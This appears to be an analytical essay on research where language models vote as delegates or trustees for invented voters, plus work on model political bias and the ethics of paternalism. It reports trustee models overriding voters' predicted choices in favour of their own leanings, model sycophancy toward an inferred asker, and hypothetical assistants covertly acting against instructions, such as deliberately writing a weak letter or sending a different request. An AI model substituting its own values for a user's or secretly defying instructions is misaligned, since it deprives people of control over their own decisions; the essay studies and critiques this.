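A high α gives more weight to the future in the first formula but to the present in the second, so a far-sighted trustee has an α near 1 in the first and near 0 in the second.

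This makes the paper's graphs hard to read. Their captions describe α as the weight on the short term relative to the long term, although the graphs average the results of both formulas. The caption for the comparison between groups of voters gives the trustee's α as 1, which is far-sighted under one formula and short-sighted under the other. The text consistently describes the trustee in these results as favouring the long term, so the researchers most likely reversed one of the scales before averaging. The results below follow the text's description.

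### Maria and Margaret

Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican who works as a manager at an arts organisation and lives with and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. It reasoned that a Republican with a business background would worry about higher taxes and prefer private insurance, even though she might welcome help with her parents' care.

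When it scored her welfare, Claude gave a yes 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no 75 and 50. It expected some disruption during the change to a new system, and Maria probably already had insurance through her job. Later, however, her parents' care could become expensive, and she might have to work fewer hours to look after them. The second formula gives:

yes: 55α + 70(1 − α) = 70 − 15α

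no: 75α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 25α

Yes scores higher when 40α is less than 20, so her vote changes to yes when α falls below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both options score 62.5, and the tie counts as a no.

Her vote depends heavily on rough guesses. If Claude had scored the long-term result of a no at 60 instead of 50, she would vote yes only if α were below a third. At 70, she would vote no for any α. Claude's reasoning also mentions that a no fits her Republican values, but the scores don't show how many points it gave for that.

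Margaret is a staunch Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren, and the proposal is a government pension for everyone over 65. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored a yes at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a no at 50 and 40, so a yes wins at every value of α. The votes differ because the researchers asked the delegate how she would vote and the trustee what would benefit her. The two roles can therefore disagree even when a person's short-term and long-term interests favor the same vote.

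### Results on contested issues

Fulay and colleagues measured how often the votes matched the model's default stance. A 57 per cent match means that, averaged over policies and prompts, the model's votes for 57 of the 100 voters agreed with its default stance. On contested issues, the default stances were mostly liberal. For example, all four models supported universal healthcare and more immigration, and opposed stricter regulation of abortion.

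Agreement with the default stance was higher for the trustee than for the delegate in all four models. The table shows the trustee that gives the most weight to the long term, and the last two columns average the results separately for the two versions of each statement.

| Model | All contested statements, delegate → trustee (%) | Original wording (%) | Reversed wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 → 72 | 58 → 74 | 57 → 70 |
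| Claude Haiku | 65 → 78 | 64 → 84 | 65 → 72 |
| GPT-4o | 63 → 83 | 64 → 90 | about 62 → 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 → 73 | 63 → 94 | about 61 → 51 |

For example, an average of 59 per cent of delegate votes across the four models supported letting more immigrants into the United States, compared with 92 per cent of trustee votes. On the proposal Margaret voted on, support rose from about 72 per cent under the delegate role to nearly 100 per cent under the trustee role. If models like these voted as trustees on behalf of a real electorate that was almost evenly divided on immigration, the electorate would therefore look nearly unanimous.

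The reversed statements show that the result is more reliable for some models than for others. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose by about the same amount under both wordings. GPT-4o mini's rose by 31 points under the original wording but fell by about 10 under the reversed one, as we would expect if the model tended to score "yes" higher whatever the proposal. Its overall rise of 11 points is therefore weak evidence that the trustee follows the model's views.

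There were exceptions in the other models too. Under the original wording, the trustee moved away from the default stance in five of the forty comparisons (ten issues for each of four models). In one of the five, Claude Sonnet opposed a minimum wage increase by default, but 72 per cent of its trustee votes supported one. Claude Sonnet had also rejected the reversed statement, which called for keeping the minimum wage where it was or lowering it. By default, GPT-4o mini supported both letting race and gender count in hiring and hiring solely on merit. A single yes or no is evidently a rough measure of a model's position on some of these issues.

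### Results where experts agree

Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent among delegate votes to nearly 100 per cent among trustee votes. Across consensus-backed issues, Claude Sonnet's trustee agreed with the experts 17 percentage points more often than its delegate. The difference was 4 points for Claude Haiku and, judging from the results for individual statements, about the same for GPT-4o. There was less room for improvement than on contested issues, because most delegate votes already agreed with the experts. For instance, GPT-4o's delegates voted in favour of fluoride in drinking water on behalf of all 100 voters.

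GPT-4o mini did about 7 points worse as a trustee than as a delegate. The researchers traced this to unstable scores on tariffs and genetically modified food. As a trustee, the model cast every vote for low tariffs, but when the researchers presented the opposite statement, it cast 97 per cent of its votes for raising tariffs. They suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores, and conclude that this kind of trustee needs a model with a certain level of reasoning ability.

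Claude Haiku had a similar problem on one issue. All its trustee votes favoured allowing genetically modified food, but when the question was reworded, 86 per cent also favoured keeping genetically modified ingredients out of food. A developer who tested only the first wording would miss the contradiction.

On these issues, the models' default stances almost always matched the experts' positions. In the text, Fulay and colleagues describe the two as identical on every consensus-backed policy, but their table of default stances shows that Claude Sonnet rejected both the statement allowing genetically modified food and the one banning it. They acknowledge that a trustee that moves towards the experts on these issues also moves towards the model's own position.

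### Which voters the trustee changed most

The trustee changed Republicans' votes far more than anyone else's. The next table shows agreement with the default stance on contested issues, averaged over the four models.

| Voters | Delegate (%) | Trustee favouring the long term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19 | 62 |
| Independents | 78 | 81 |
| Democrats | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
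| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

Republicans account for more than the whole average increase. They make up 36 per cent of the sample, so their rise of 43 points adds about 15 points to the average. Independents add less than one point, and Democrats subtract about two. The total is about 14 points, close to the average rise in the four models' overall results. The trustee role also narrows the gap between Republicans and Democrats from 73 points to 24.

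The delegate's votes put Republicans and Democrats very far apart, given that the issues include sex education and prison sentences. Simulated voters tend to exaggerate party differences, so the delegate may have made these Republicans more uniform than real ones. If it did, some of the 43-point rise comes from the delegate's errors. That would change the size of the effect more than its direction, since the trustee's 62 per cent doesn't depend on how accurately the delegate predicted votes.

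Lower-income voters gained 22 points of agreement with the default stance, compared with 5 for those earning over $100,000. Fulay and colleagues report party and income separately, so it isn't clear how far the two patterns overlap. Part of the income pattern may reflect party, if the model that wrote the biographies made poorer voters Republican more often. But several proposals, such as a higher minimum wage and free housing for homeless people, would help people with little money, and a trustee should take that into account.

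On consensus-backed issues, the same groups moved towards the experts. Agreement rose from 68 to 87 per cent among Republicans and from 79 to 88 per cent among voters with incomes under $50,000. Someone who thinks a good representative should follow the evidence on vaccines will see these as gains. The 43-point change on contested issues is harder to defend, because the change is largest for the voters whose views differ most from the model's.

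### Larger and smaller models

Larger models generally showed a larger trustee-delegate gap, which is the trustee's agreement with the default stance minus the delegate's. On contested issues, the gap was 15 points for Claude Sonnet and 13 for Claude Haiku. It was 20 points for GPT-4o and about 10 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at taking different voters' points of view, and cite earlier work in which larger models were also more biased.

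Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. The two Claude models differ by only two points, and without the reversed statements, GPT-4o mini's gap would have been much larger, at 31 points, more than any other model's under the original wording.

### What the authors say the study cannot show

Fulay and colleagues say the main limitation is that the voters were invented. A model wrote both the biographies and the preferences in them, so no one can check whether Maria's delegate predicted her vote correctly or whether universal healthcare would have been good for her. They recommend repeating the work with real people and finding out whether those people would accept a trustee once they understood what they might lose by having one.

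The experiment also covered only American policies and voters. Results might differ in countries with different parties or different expectations of representatives. In Britain, for example, universal healthcare has existed for decades, and a Conservative voter might well support it. Finally, the experiment used expert consensus as a stand-in for a good decision, although that consensus may change as evidence accumulates. The researchers would prefer a dataset that separated choices reflecting short-term preferences from those serving long-term interests, but such data are hard to define and collect.

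The researchers also raise ethical concerns. They want systems to tell users if they act as trustees, and they warn that widespread use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

### Newer models and real voters

Newer models have replaced all four that the study used. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) already tested agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages in the tables describe older models, and it would be a mistake to apply them to current ones. The original study cost about $500, so almost any research group could afford to repeat it, but no one appears to have published a replication on newer models. There doesn't seem to be one with real voters either.

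More recent work has tested parts of the argument, including the claim that models have political leanings they could rely on as trustees. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a 2026 study of how people rate models' answers, found that the default answers of every model except Grok received more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average. The leanings varied by issue, and on a few issues most models' answers received more approval from conservatives.

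The way researchers ask also affects the political leaning they find. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The models agreed most with politicians on the left and steadily less with those further right. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes did not show the same leftward lean. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates.

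The statements in the American experiment are one sentence long and resemble the questionnaire more than a referendum. If current models are more cautious about concrete proposals, they might by default favor leaving the law unchanged on a real ballot measure, and a trustee that moved towards that default would vote "no" more often. Barmettler did not give the models a person to represent, so his study can't show whether a trustee would do this.

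Two studies tested delegates with real people, but neither included a trustee for comparison. Anthis and colleagues recruited 746 people. An AI agent interviewed each person and then argued on their behalf about how to divide a budget for AI safety. Most participants preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class experiment in which students tried to build agents that would vote as they would. The agents had trouble following their instructions and understood little about how the students would trade one issue against another.

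A model's own views may influence delegates as well. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents write opinions for their users and join discussions while the users are away. Michiel Bakker, who co-authored the delegate and trustee experiment, also worked on this project. Opinions that agents wrote from their general notes about users had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, where 1 would mean identical. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same words.

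Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues consider this a sign that the model's own leanings fill the gaps in what it knows about the user, but they had only 33 opinions from interviews and could not isolate the cause. If they are right, a delegate that knows little about someone could also drift towards the model's default stance. The delegates in the American experiment had more information, because the invented voters came with full biographies, including their party.

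*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) comes closest to testing a trustee with real voters. The researchers gave a language model the views and priorities of survey respondents on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and asked it to recommend a party to each. For just over half of the respondents, the recommended party would have matched their views on these issues better than the one they had voted for. The improvement was much larger among people with little formal education or little interest in politics.

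This model sometimes departed from how a person had voted, as a trustee might, but it did so to serve preferences the person had stated and didn't estimate anyone's welfare thirty years ahead. The researchers caution that a better match on three issues doesn't mean a voter would have benefited from switching, because people choose parties for dozens of other reasons. The 58-year-old woman might still vote for her usual party because she trusts its leader, even if she disagrees with its pension policy.

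## Why the trustee moved towards the model's own views

When GPT-4o voted as a trustee, it supported universal healthcare, a government pension and free housing for homeless people on behalf of nearly all 100 invented voters. Six of them earn more than $200,000 a year and would probably pay more towards the three policies than they got back. Fulay and colleagues conclude that a model asked what is best for someone in the long term tends to rely on its own biases. That may be right, but the study's design doesn't rule out other explanations, some of which we can check against the agreement rates in the paper's appendix.

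### What the trustee prompts ask about

All six trustee prompts ask how well the person would fare, and none mentions religion, moral conviction or politics. One lists financial, social, personal and professional benefits, and another lists money, relationships, happiness and career. A retired Catholic who considers abortion a grave wrong may care more about a vote on stricter regulation than about any other. But stricter regulation would not change his income or friendships, so a model that took these prompts literally would give yes and no similar scores. His convictions would affect the scores only if the model predicted that he would be happier living under a law he considers just.

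If this explains the result, the trustee should move furthest on policies that give voters money or services, and it does. On healthcare, pensions and housing, averaged over both wordings, GPT-4o agrees with its default stance 31 percentage points more often as a trustee than as a delegate, and Claude Sonnet 27 points more often. On abortion, immigration, sex education and meat, where most voters have less to gain personally, the differences are 23 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Claude Sonnet. The grouping is rough, and the smaller differences still need explaining. Attention to a voter's own money and career does not easily explain why GPT-4o supports more immigration on behalf of 98 people in 100.

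The shift may also have arisen partly because the model uses the same beliefs about what policies do when it acts as a trustee and when it gives its default stance. Predicting Maria's vote on universal healthcare mostly requires knowing how Republicans in management jobs vote. Scoring her welfare requires estimating what the policy would do to her bills, and judging whether the policy is good for society requires much the same estimate. Even an impartial adviser with accurate beliefs might therefore agree with its own default stance more often as a trustee than as a delegate, so "bias" is too strong a word for this part of the shift.

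But shared beliefs do not easily explain why the trustee's votes were nearly unanimous. A policy can benefit society while costing many people more than they gain, and a trustee that serves one person at a time should vote against it on behalf of those people. GPT-4o almost never did so on healthcare, pensions or housing. Either its scores left out the taxes, or they counted the benefit to high earners of living in a more equal country as enough to outweigh them.

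The voting rule can also turn a modest leaning into a near-unanimous vote, because it counts a margin of half a point as much as one of forty. Suppose the margins for 100 voters follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the average margin is zero, the votes split evenly. If the model's opinion of the policy adds 5 points to every yes score, about 84 of the votes are yes, and if it adds 10, about 98 are. Ten points is not a large difference on a scale of 100, so a near-unanimous vote doesn't show that the model rated the policy much higher than the alternative.

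### A tendency to favour yes

Some people agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence bias. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that earlier research has documented this bias in language models. A trustee with this bias would score yes higher on most proposals. Because the models' default answer to most of the original statements is also yes, such a trustee would appear to move towards the model's views, whatever those views were.

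On seven issues (the minimum wage, healthcare, sex education, meat, immigration, pensions and housing), the usual default is yes to the original statement and no to the reversed one. These issues help distinguish a trustee that follows the model's views from one that simply favours yes. A trustee that follows the model's views should agree with the default more often under both wordings, while one that favours yes should agree less often under the reversed wording. The table averages the published rates over these issues, leaving out the minimum wage for Claude Sonnet because that model's default was no under both wordings.

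| Model | Original wording, default yes: delegate → trustee (%) | Reversed wording, default no: delegate → trustee (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 → 99 | 61 → 83 |
| Claude Sonnet | 61 → 84 | 56 → 75 |
| Claude Haiku | 67 → 98 | 64 → 69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67 → 100 | 53 → 43 |

The effect remains in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet when the statements are reversed, but disappears in GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's rise is 10 points smaller under the reversed wording, so a tendency to say yes may contribute to it, but most of the rise remains. Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's trustee votes supported the original statements and only 43 per cent rejected the reversed ones, so it must have supported both versions at least 57 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives minimums of about 30 per cent for Claude Haiku, 16 per cent for GPT-4o and 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet.

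Claude Haiku does better than its average suggests. On five of the seven issues, its agreement under the reversed wording rises from 71 to 86 per cent, but it falls sharply on meat and pensions. The meat statements are a poor test, because someone can consistently think that people should eat less meat and that the government should not interfere. The pension statements conflict more directly, and even delegates gave inconsistent answers to them. In 65 per cent of votes, GPT-4o mini's delegates supported a government pension for everyone over 65, but in 97 per cent they agreed that people should earn pensions individually instead.

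The abortion statements help distinguish a move towards the model's own view from a tendency to answer yes, because all four models reject stricter regulation by default and support less restrictive laws. The GPT-4o trustee's agreement with the default rises on both statements, from 51 to 66 per cent on one and from 48 to 71 per cent on the other. For GPT-4o mini, agreement falls from 59 to 52 per cent where the default is no and rises from 61 to 90 per cent where it is yes, which is consistent with a tendency to answer yes.

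The check may overstate how often GPT-4o agrees with its default, because ties count as a no, which means agreement under the reversed wording. A statement that people should earn their pensions individually might sound like no change, so a model could give both outcomes the same score. Ties are quite likely if models score in round numbers, as GPT-4o did for Margaret. But ties can't explain the rises under the original wording or the greater support for less restrictive abortion laws, because those required yes votes.

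The movement towards experts, the more welcome half of the result, also weakens with rewording. Each of the five consensus-backed issues has one statement that experts reject. On these statements, Claude Sonnet's agreement with the experts rises from 78 per cent as a delegate to 99 per cent as a trustee. GPT-4o's rises only from 80 to 83 per cent, while Claude Haiku's falls from 86 to 79 per cent and GPT-4o mini's from 79 per cent to below 50. Of the four models, only Claude Sonnet clearly voted more like the experts as a trustee whichever way the researchers phrased the question.

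### The delegate as a baseline

The size of the shift depends on the delegates as well as the trustee, and the delegates may have exaggerated the difference between the parties. They agreed with the default stance in 19 per cent of votes cast on behalf of Republicans and 92 per cent of those cast on behalf of Democrats. If the true figures were 35 and 80, the rise in agreement for Republicans would shrink from 43 points to 27, and the 6-point fall for Democrats would become a 6-point rise.

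Across the whole sample, however, the two corrections nearly cancel out. The delegates' average agreement would change from about 62 to 63 per cent, so the average rise would still be about 13 points. Exaggerated partisanship could explain much of the difference between the parties, but hardly any of the overall shift, unless the models exaggerate one party's views much more than the other's.

### When the model already agrees with the experts

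On consensus-backed issues, a trustee that moves towards the experts nearly always moves towards the model's default stance as well. This could happen for two reasons, and the votes would be the same either way. Thinking about consequences may improve the model's judgement, which then leads it to the experts' position where the evidence is strong. Or the trustee may only express the model's leanings, which happen to match the experts' view on these five issues.

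The one apparent exception is Claude Sonnet's default on allowing genetically modified organisms in food "because they are safe to consume", which is recorded as no. The entry could be a misprint, or Claude may have objected to the reason given in the statement. Agreement on this statement was 87 per cent for the delegate and 96 per cent for the trustee. If agreement meant voting no, Claude would have rejected both allowing such food and banning it for almost every voter. More likely, it voted yes and the rates measure agreement with the experts. If the default really was no, this is the only consensus-backed statement on which a trustee moved towards the experts and away from the model's own stance, but a nine-point rise by one model on one statement is very weak evidence.

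A better test would use policies on which the model and the experts disagree, and researchers could create that disagreement through training. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, examined LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two experimental models with opposite leanings that came from further training on politically skewed text. Suppose a model like RightwingGPT opposed limits on carbon emissions by default. If it voted for them as a trustee, that would be evidence of judgement, whereas a vote against them would be better explained by its leaning.

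A model that always agreed with experts could still be a poor trustee, because agreement about facts seldom settles how a particular person should vote. For tariffs, Fulay and colleagues cite surveys of economists. Economists who favour free trade generally argue that it makes a country richer overall, but some of its workers can still lose their jobs. Seventeen of the invented voters work in production, transport or materials, and a tariff might protect the job of anyone whose factory competes with imports. Claude Sonnet's trustee opposed higher tariffs in 99 per cent of its votes, so it must have opposed them for nearly all of these 17. Someone acting for the whole country could accept some job losses, but a trustee for one factory worker would have to show that cheaper goods and a stronger economy were worth more to her than the protection.

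The dispute over fluoride is only partly factual. "Delegates and Trustees" cites a 2024 review of the evidence by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, and a 2015 federal recommendation. In 2025, Utah and Florida banned the addition of fluoride to public water. People disagree about which doses are safe and how much fluoridated water still helps now that most toothpaste contains fluoride. Further research could narrow those disagreements. But people also disagree about whether a government should add anything to everyone's water for the sake of their health, and a dentist has no special authority on that. Two voters could accept all the same studies and still vote differently, yet GPT-4o's trustee voted to keep fluoride on behalf of all 100.

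### Where default stances come from

Some of the leaning probably comes from training on human preferences. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on one topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

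The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, without any data on what people like. They used four datasets, covering everyday facts, science, Wikipedia entries and questions that tend to elicit false answers. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

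It isn't clear why the trustee moved towards the model's own views. Political content made up about 2 per cent of one dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also considered whether false and right-leaning statements share a style, such as frequent negation. A simple program that looks only at short word sequences showed a similar leaning on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets.

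One possible explanation is that left-leaning statements are true more often, but the results by topic give this limited support. The models trained on facts leaned left on climate change and renewable energy, where science bears on policy, but they leaned furthest left on labour unions, where it is much less relevant. They preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. They had almost no leaning on healthcare or the minimum wage, two issues from the voting experiment, whereas the reward models trained on human preferences favoured the left on both, so raters' preferences seem the more probable source of the leaning on those issues. However, the models trained on facts were small, and the political statements may be biased because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them.

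Other evidence points to the later stages of training. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* reports that models refined with human feedback tend towards the views of liberal, better-educated and higher-income people. Rozado found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, leaned less than chatbots. He warns that base models often answer incoherently, which could hide some of their leaning.

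### Disputes over measuring the leaning

Many researchers distrust forced choices like the yes-or-no answers that served as default stances in the voting experiment. Much of the older evidence comes from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) uses the quiz but concedes that nobody has validated it scientifically, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) had to reconstruct its unpublished scoring formula. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that a multiple-choice test also covers little of what people ask chatbots.

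The answer format can change which model appears most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B had the highest bias score when it had to pick an answer and the lowest when it could write freely. That study concerned gender, and the model that graded the free answers may have missed some bias.

But forced choice alone can't explain the political leaning. Rozado tested chatbots with three political quizzes and three measures of free text. He compared their phrasing with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model classify their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. On average, the chatbots leaned left on the quizzes and on all three measures of free text. His methods have weaknesses too, since the same language model judged both the recommendations and the warmth.

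The models' political leaning also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. On the 500 most partisan questions, 70 to 77 per cent of the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' answers. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

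Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to guess who was asking when the prompt gave no identity, and 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. In a separate test on 30 questions, the models said 75 per cent of the time that the person wanted to hear the answer Democrats prefer. The default stance may therefore be partly tailored to an assumed academic asker. The lopsided shifts are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model that starts well to the left has more room to move right. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect how it chose its answer. They still regard the leftward leaning under ordinary test conditions as real.

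The biographies given to the trustee in the voting experiment describe someone other than the person asking. If Margaret herself had told GPT-4o that she was a staunch Republican and asked whether a government pension would be good for her, it might have scored the pension lower. That score would look less biased, but the model might only be fitting it to what she seemed to want.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the replies of 24 models to 30 political questions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. They perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, and the second strongest in those of xAI, Elon Musk's company. Yet a year later, *Political Neutrality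 as Balanced Approval* found that xAI's Grok was the one exception to the liberal lean. The two studies used different versions of Grok and different questions, so we can't tell how much the model itself had changed.

Ratings of slant, like the voting experiment, don't show whether the model is right. Hall points out that people may see a correct answer as slanted, and that a neutral-sounding answer may be wrong. A model that accurately reported the evidence on vaccines could be rated as slanted for doing so. Ratings do show that people with different views can approve of the same answer. When *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* tested replies that gave each side one short paragraph, the two sides' approval differed by less than 5 percentage points on average. A trustee casting a vote can't present both sides this way, because it has to choose one.

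Developers' own tests mostly examine how a model discusses politics. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that approach an issue from opposing sides, and checked whether the model helped both equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which is an obvious weakness, though it scored two competitors above itself and agreed with GPT-5's grading on 92 per cent of pairs. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

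OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, some neutral and some angrily partisan, and used GPT-5 to check the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than its predecessors, and that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* criticises developers' tests for being proprietary and opaque, and for not measuring what people think of the answers. The first criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions.

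Newer methods also avoid asking models for a verdict. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares a model's tone and helpfulness on matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) has models respond to real posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties.

None of these tests measures what a trustee does. GPT-4o scored 0.107 on OpenAI's scale, where 0 is the least biased and 1 the most, and OpenAI describes bias at that level as infrequent and mild. In the voting experiment, though, GPT-4o chose a government pension for practically every voter. A model can present both sides of the pension debate fairly and still score a yes ten points higher than a no for nearly everyone when it has to rate their welfare.

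## When a model may override what a person asks for

GPT-4o predicted that Margaret, the invented Republican, would vote against a government pension, but it scored the pension as better for her and voted yes. Even if the score was right and she benefited, the vote may not have been justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or serve her interests or values. If Margaret were real and had never agreed to have a trustee, the vote would meet all three conditions.

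### The case for deference

When the payroll clerk asks a chatbot for a resignation letter so that he can make furniture, one reason to write it is that the decision is about his own life. In Kantian ethics, taking even a foolish decision away from a competent adult treats him as a mere means to his own good. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, whether or not it is the best in itself. On this view, running his own life is part of what is good for the clerk, and a trustee that considers only his money, relationships and career leaves it out.

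The clerk also knows things the chatbot doesn't. It has only a few paragraphs about him, and he may not have mentioned that his manager bullies him or that his brother has offered him a workshop. And people get better at decisions by making them and living with the results, so a clerk who leaves every hard choice to a chatbot for ten years may end up worse at choosing.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. The clerk's knowledge and his chance to learn are both matters of utility, and Dworkin argues that utility can establish only a presumption against interfering. The clerk knows his office better than any chatbot, but he doesn't know about the long-service award, and he is unlikely to resign from eleven-year jobs often enough to learn from practice. The argument from free choice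 is harder to answer, although Dworkin thinks that it too allows some paternalism. For example, Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose the freedom to make later choices.

### The case for judgement

The basic argument for paternalism, as Arneson (1998) puts it in *Paternalism*, is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. That argument ignores how we prevent the harm. A better one starts from what people would accept in advance. The clerk knows that he sometimes acts on wrong information, that he can make rash decisions on a bad Sunday night, and that he cares too little about money he will receive later. He might therefore agree to some limits on himself, just as someone who knows she undervalues her future safety might agree to a seat belt law. Overriding him would then carry out a judgement that he had made,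 or would have made, on a calmer day. Obeying him can also harm him, since a chatbot that writes the letter without comment helps him lose half a year's salary.

However, even if he would have agreed, he hasn't actually done so, and a chatbot can usually ask him. His later objections don't settle the matter either, since he might resent either losing the salary or having been kept at his desk. A model may also have caused the approval it later receives, as with Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her diet.

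Arneson also reports the practical objection that a policy of permitting paternalism does more harm in the long run than a strict refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this depends on whether we can tell the good cases from the bad ones beforehand. A friend who has known the clerk for years might be able to. A model can't make an exception for him without making the same exception for everyone whose message looks like his, including people who have planned their resignation for years and know exactly what they will give up.

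### Four ways of not doing as asked

Much of the disagreement comes from treating very different acts as one.

| What the model does | In the clerk's case | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds agreement | Writes the letter but doesn't call the plan a good one | Everything he could do before |
| Advises against | Tells him about the award, suggests waiting, and writes the letter if he still wants it | Everything, with more information |
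| Refuses to help | Declines to write the letter | Write it himself or use another program |
| Acts against the instruction | Sends his manager a request for unpaid leave instead | Repair the damage, if he finds out in time |

A model needs hardly any justification for withholding agreement, because nobody has a right to be told that a plan is good. Models should probably withhold agreement more often, given how flattery affects people's judgement. But the Stanford Encyclopedia counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference, alongside lying. A chatbot that kept quiet about a vacancy at a furniture maker's to keep the clerk in his secure job would be treating him paternalistically, even though it appeared to do nothing.

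Advice leaves the decision with the clerk but can still steer it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a change in how choices are presented a "nudge" if it predictably alters behaviour without removing any option. Sunstein's examples range from warnings and reminders to subliminal messages about healthy eating, so an influence can keep every option open and still be disrespectful. If the chatbot told the clerk only about workshops that had failed, it would mislead him even if every story were true. He could fairly ask whether the advice would still have worked on him if he had known how the chatbot chose its examples.

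How serious a refusal is depends on what else the user can do. If a model won't write his resignation letter, he can write it himself. But if the model controlled his bank account and wouldn't pay the deposit on a workshop, its refusal would amount to a veto. The reason for refusing also matters. A model that declines to write lies about his manager isn't being paternalistic, because it is protecting the manager rather than him.

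A model that acts against a person's instruction generally has to deceive them, because they would stop it if they knew. Deliberately writing a weak letter counts as acting against an instruction, even though it looks like help. So does casting a vote the person has forbidden, which is especially hard to justify because they can't take the vote back. Advising, refusing, writing the weak letter and casting the vote can't be strictly ranked, though, because an open refusal can respect a person more than advice that works by frightening them.

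### False beliefs and unwelcome values

In Mill's best-known example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it can be right to stop him even if he knows.

Soft paternalism gives a chatbot very little licence to override anyone in conversation, because it can just tell the clerk about the award. It matters more when a model works unattended. Suppose the clerk has told an assistant to send his resignation letter at midnight, and at eleven, while he is asleep, the assistant finds the council's rules on long service. Holding the letter until he wakes up is equivalent to stopping him at the bridge. If he reads the rules in the morning and still wants to resign, the assistant should send it.

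The encyclopedia also distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only with means likely to defeat a person's own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. A weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps from a window because he falsely believes he will float, but not someone who jumps because he values spontaneity. Similarly, the clerk's ignorance of the award is a false belief, but his view that making chairs is worth a lower income is a value. A model that overrode that view would be replacing his values with its own or its developer's.

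Many cases fall between the two. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks whether a person's value judgements are mistaken by a standard within her own evaluative point of view or only by one wholly outside it. Her point of view can include her "true" or "ideal" self. The clerk's plan would be mistaken by his own standards if it took away the evenings he values most. This category is useful but easy to abuse, because a model that has read a page about someone can describe an ideal self who wants whatever the model scores highest. A reasonable check is to show the clerk the conflict and ask whether he recognises it, which again favours advising over overriding.

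Mill would also reverse the burden of proof for children, so that anyone who objects to paternalism towards a child has to give a reason. This is hard to apply to chatbots because the user's age is often unknown.

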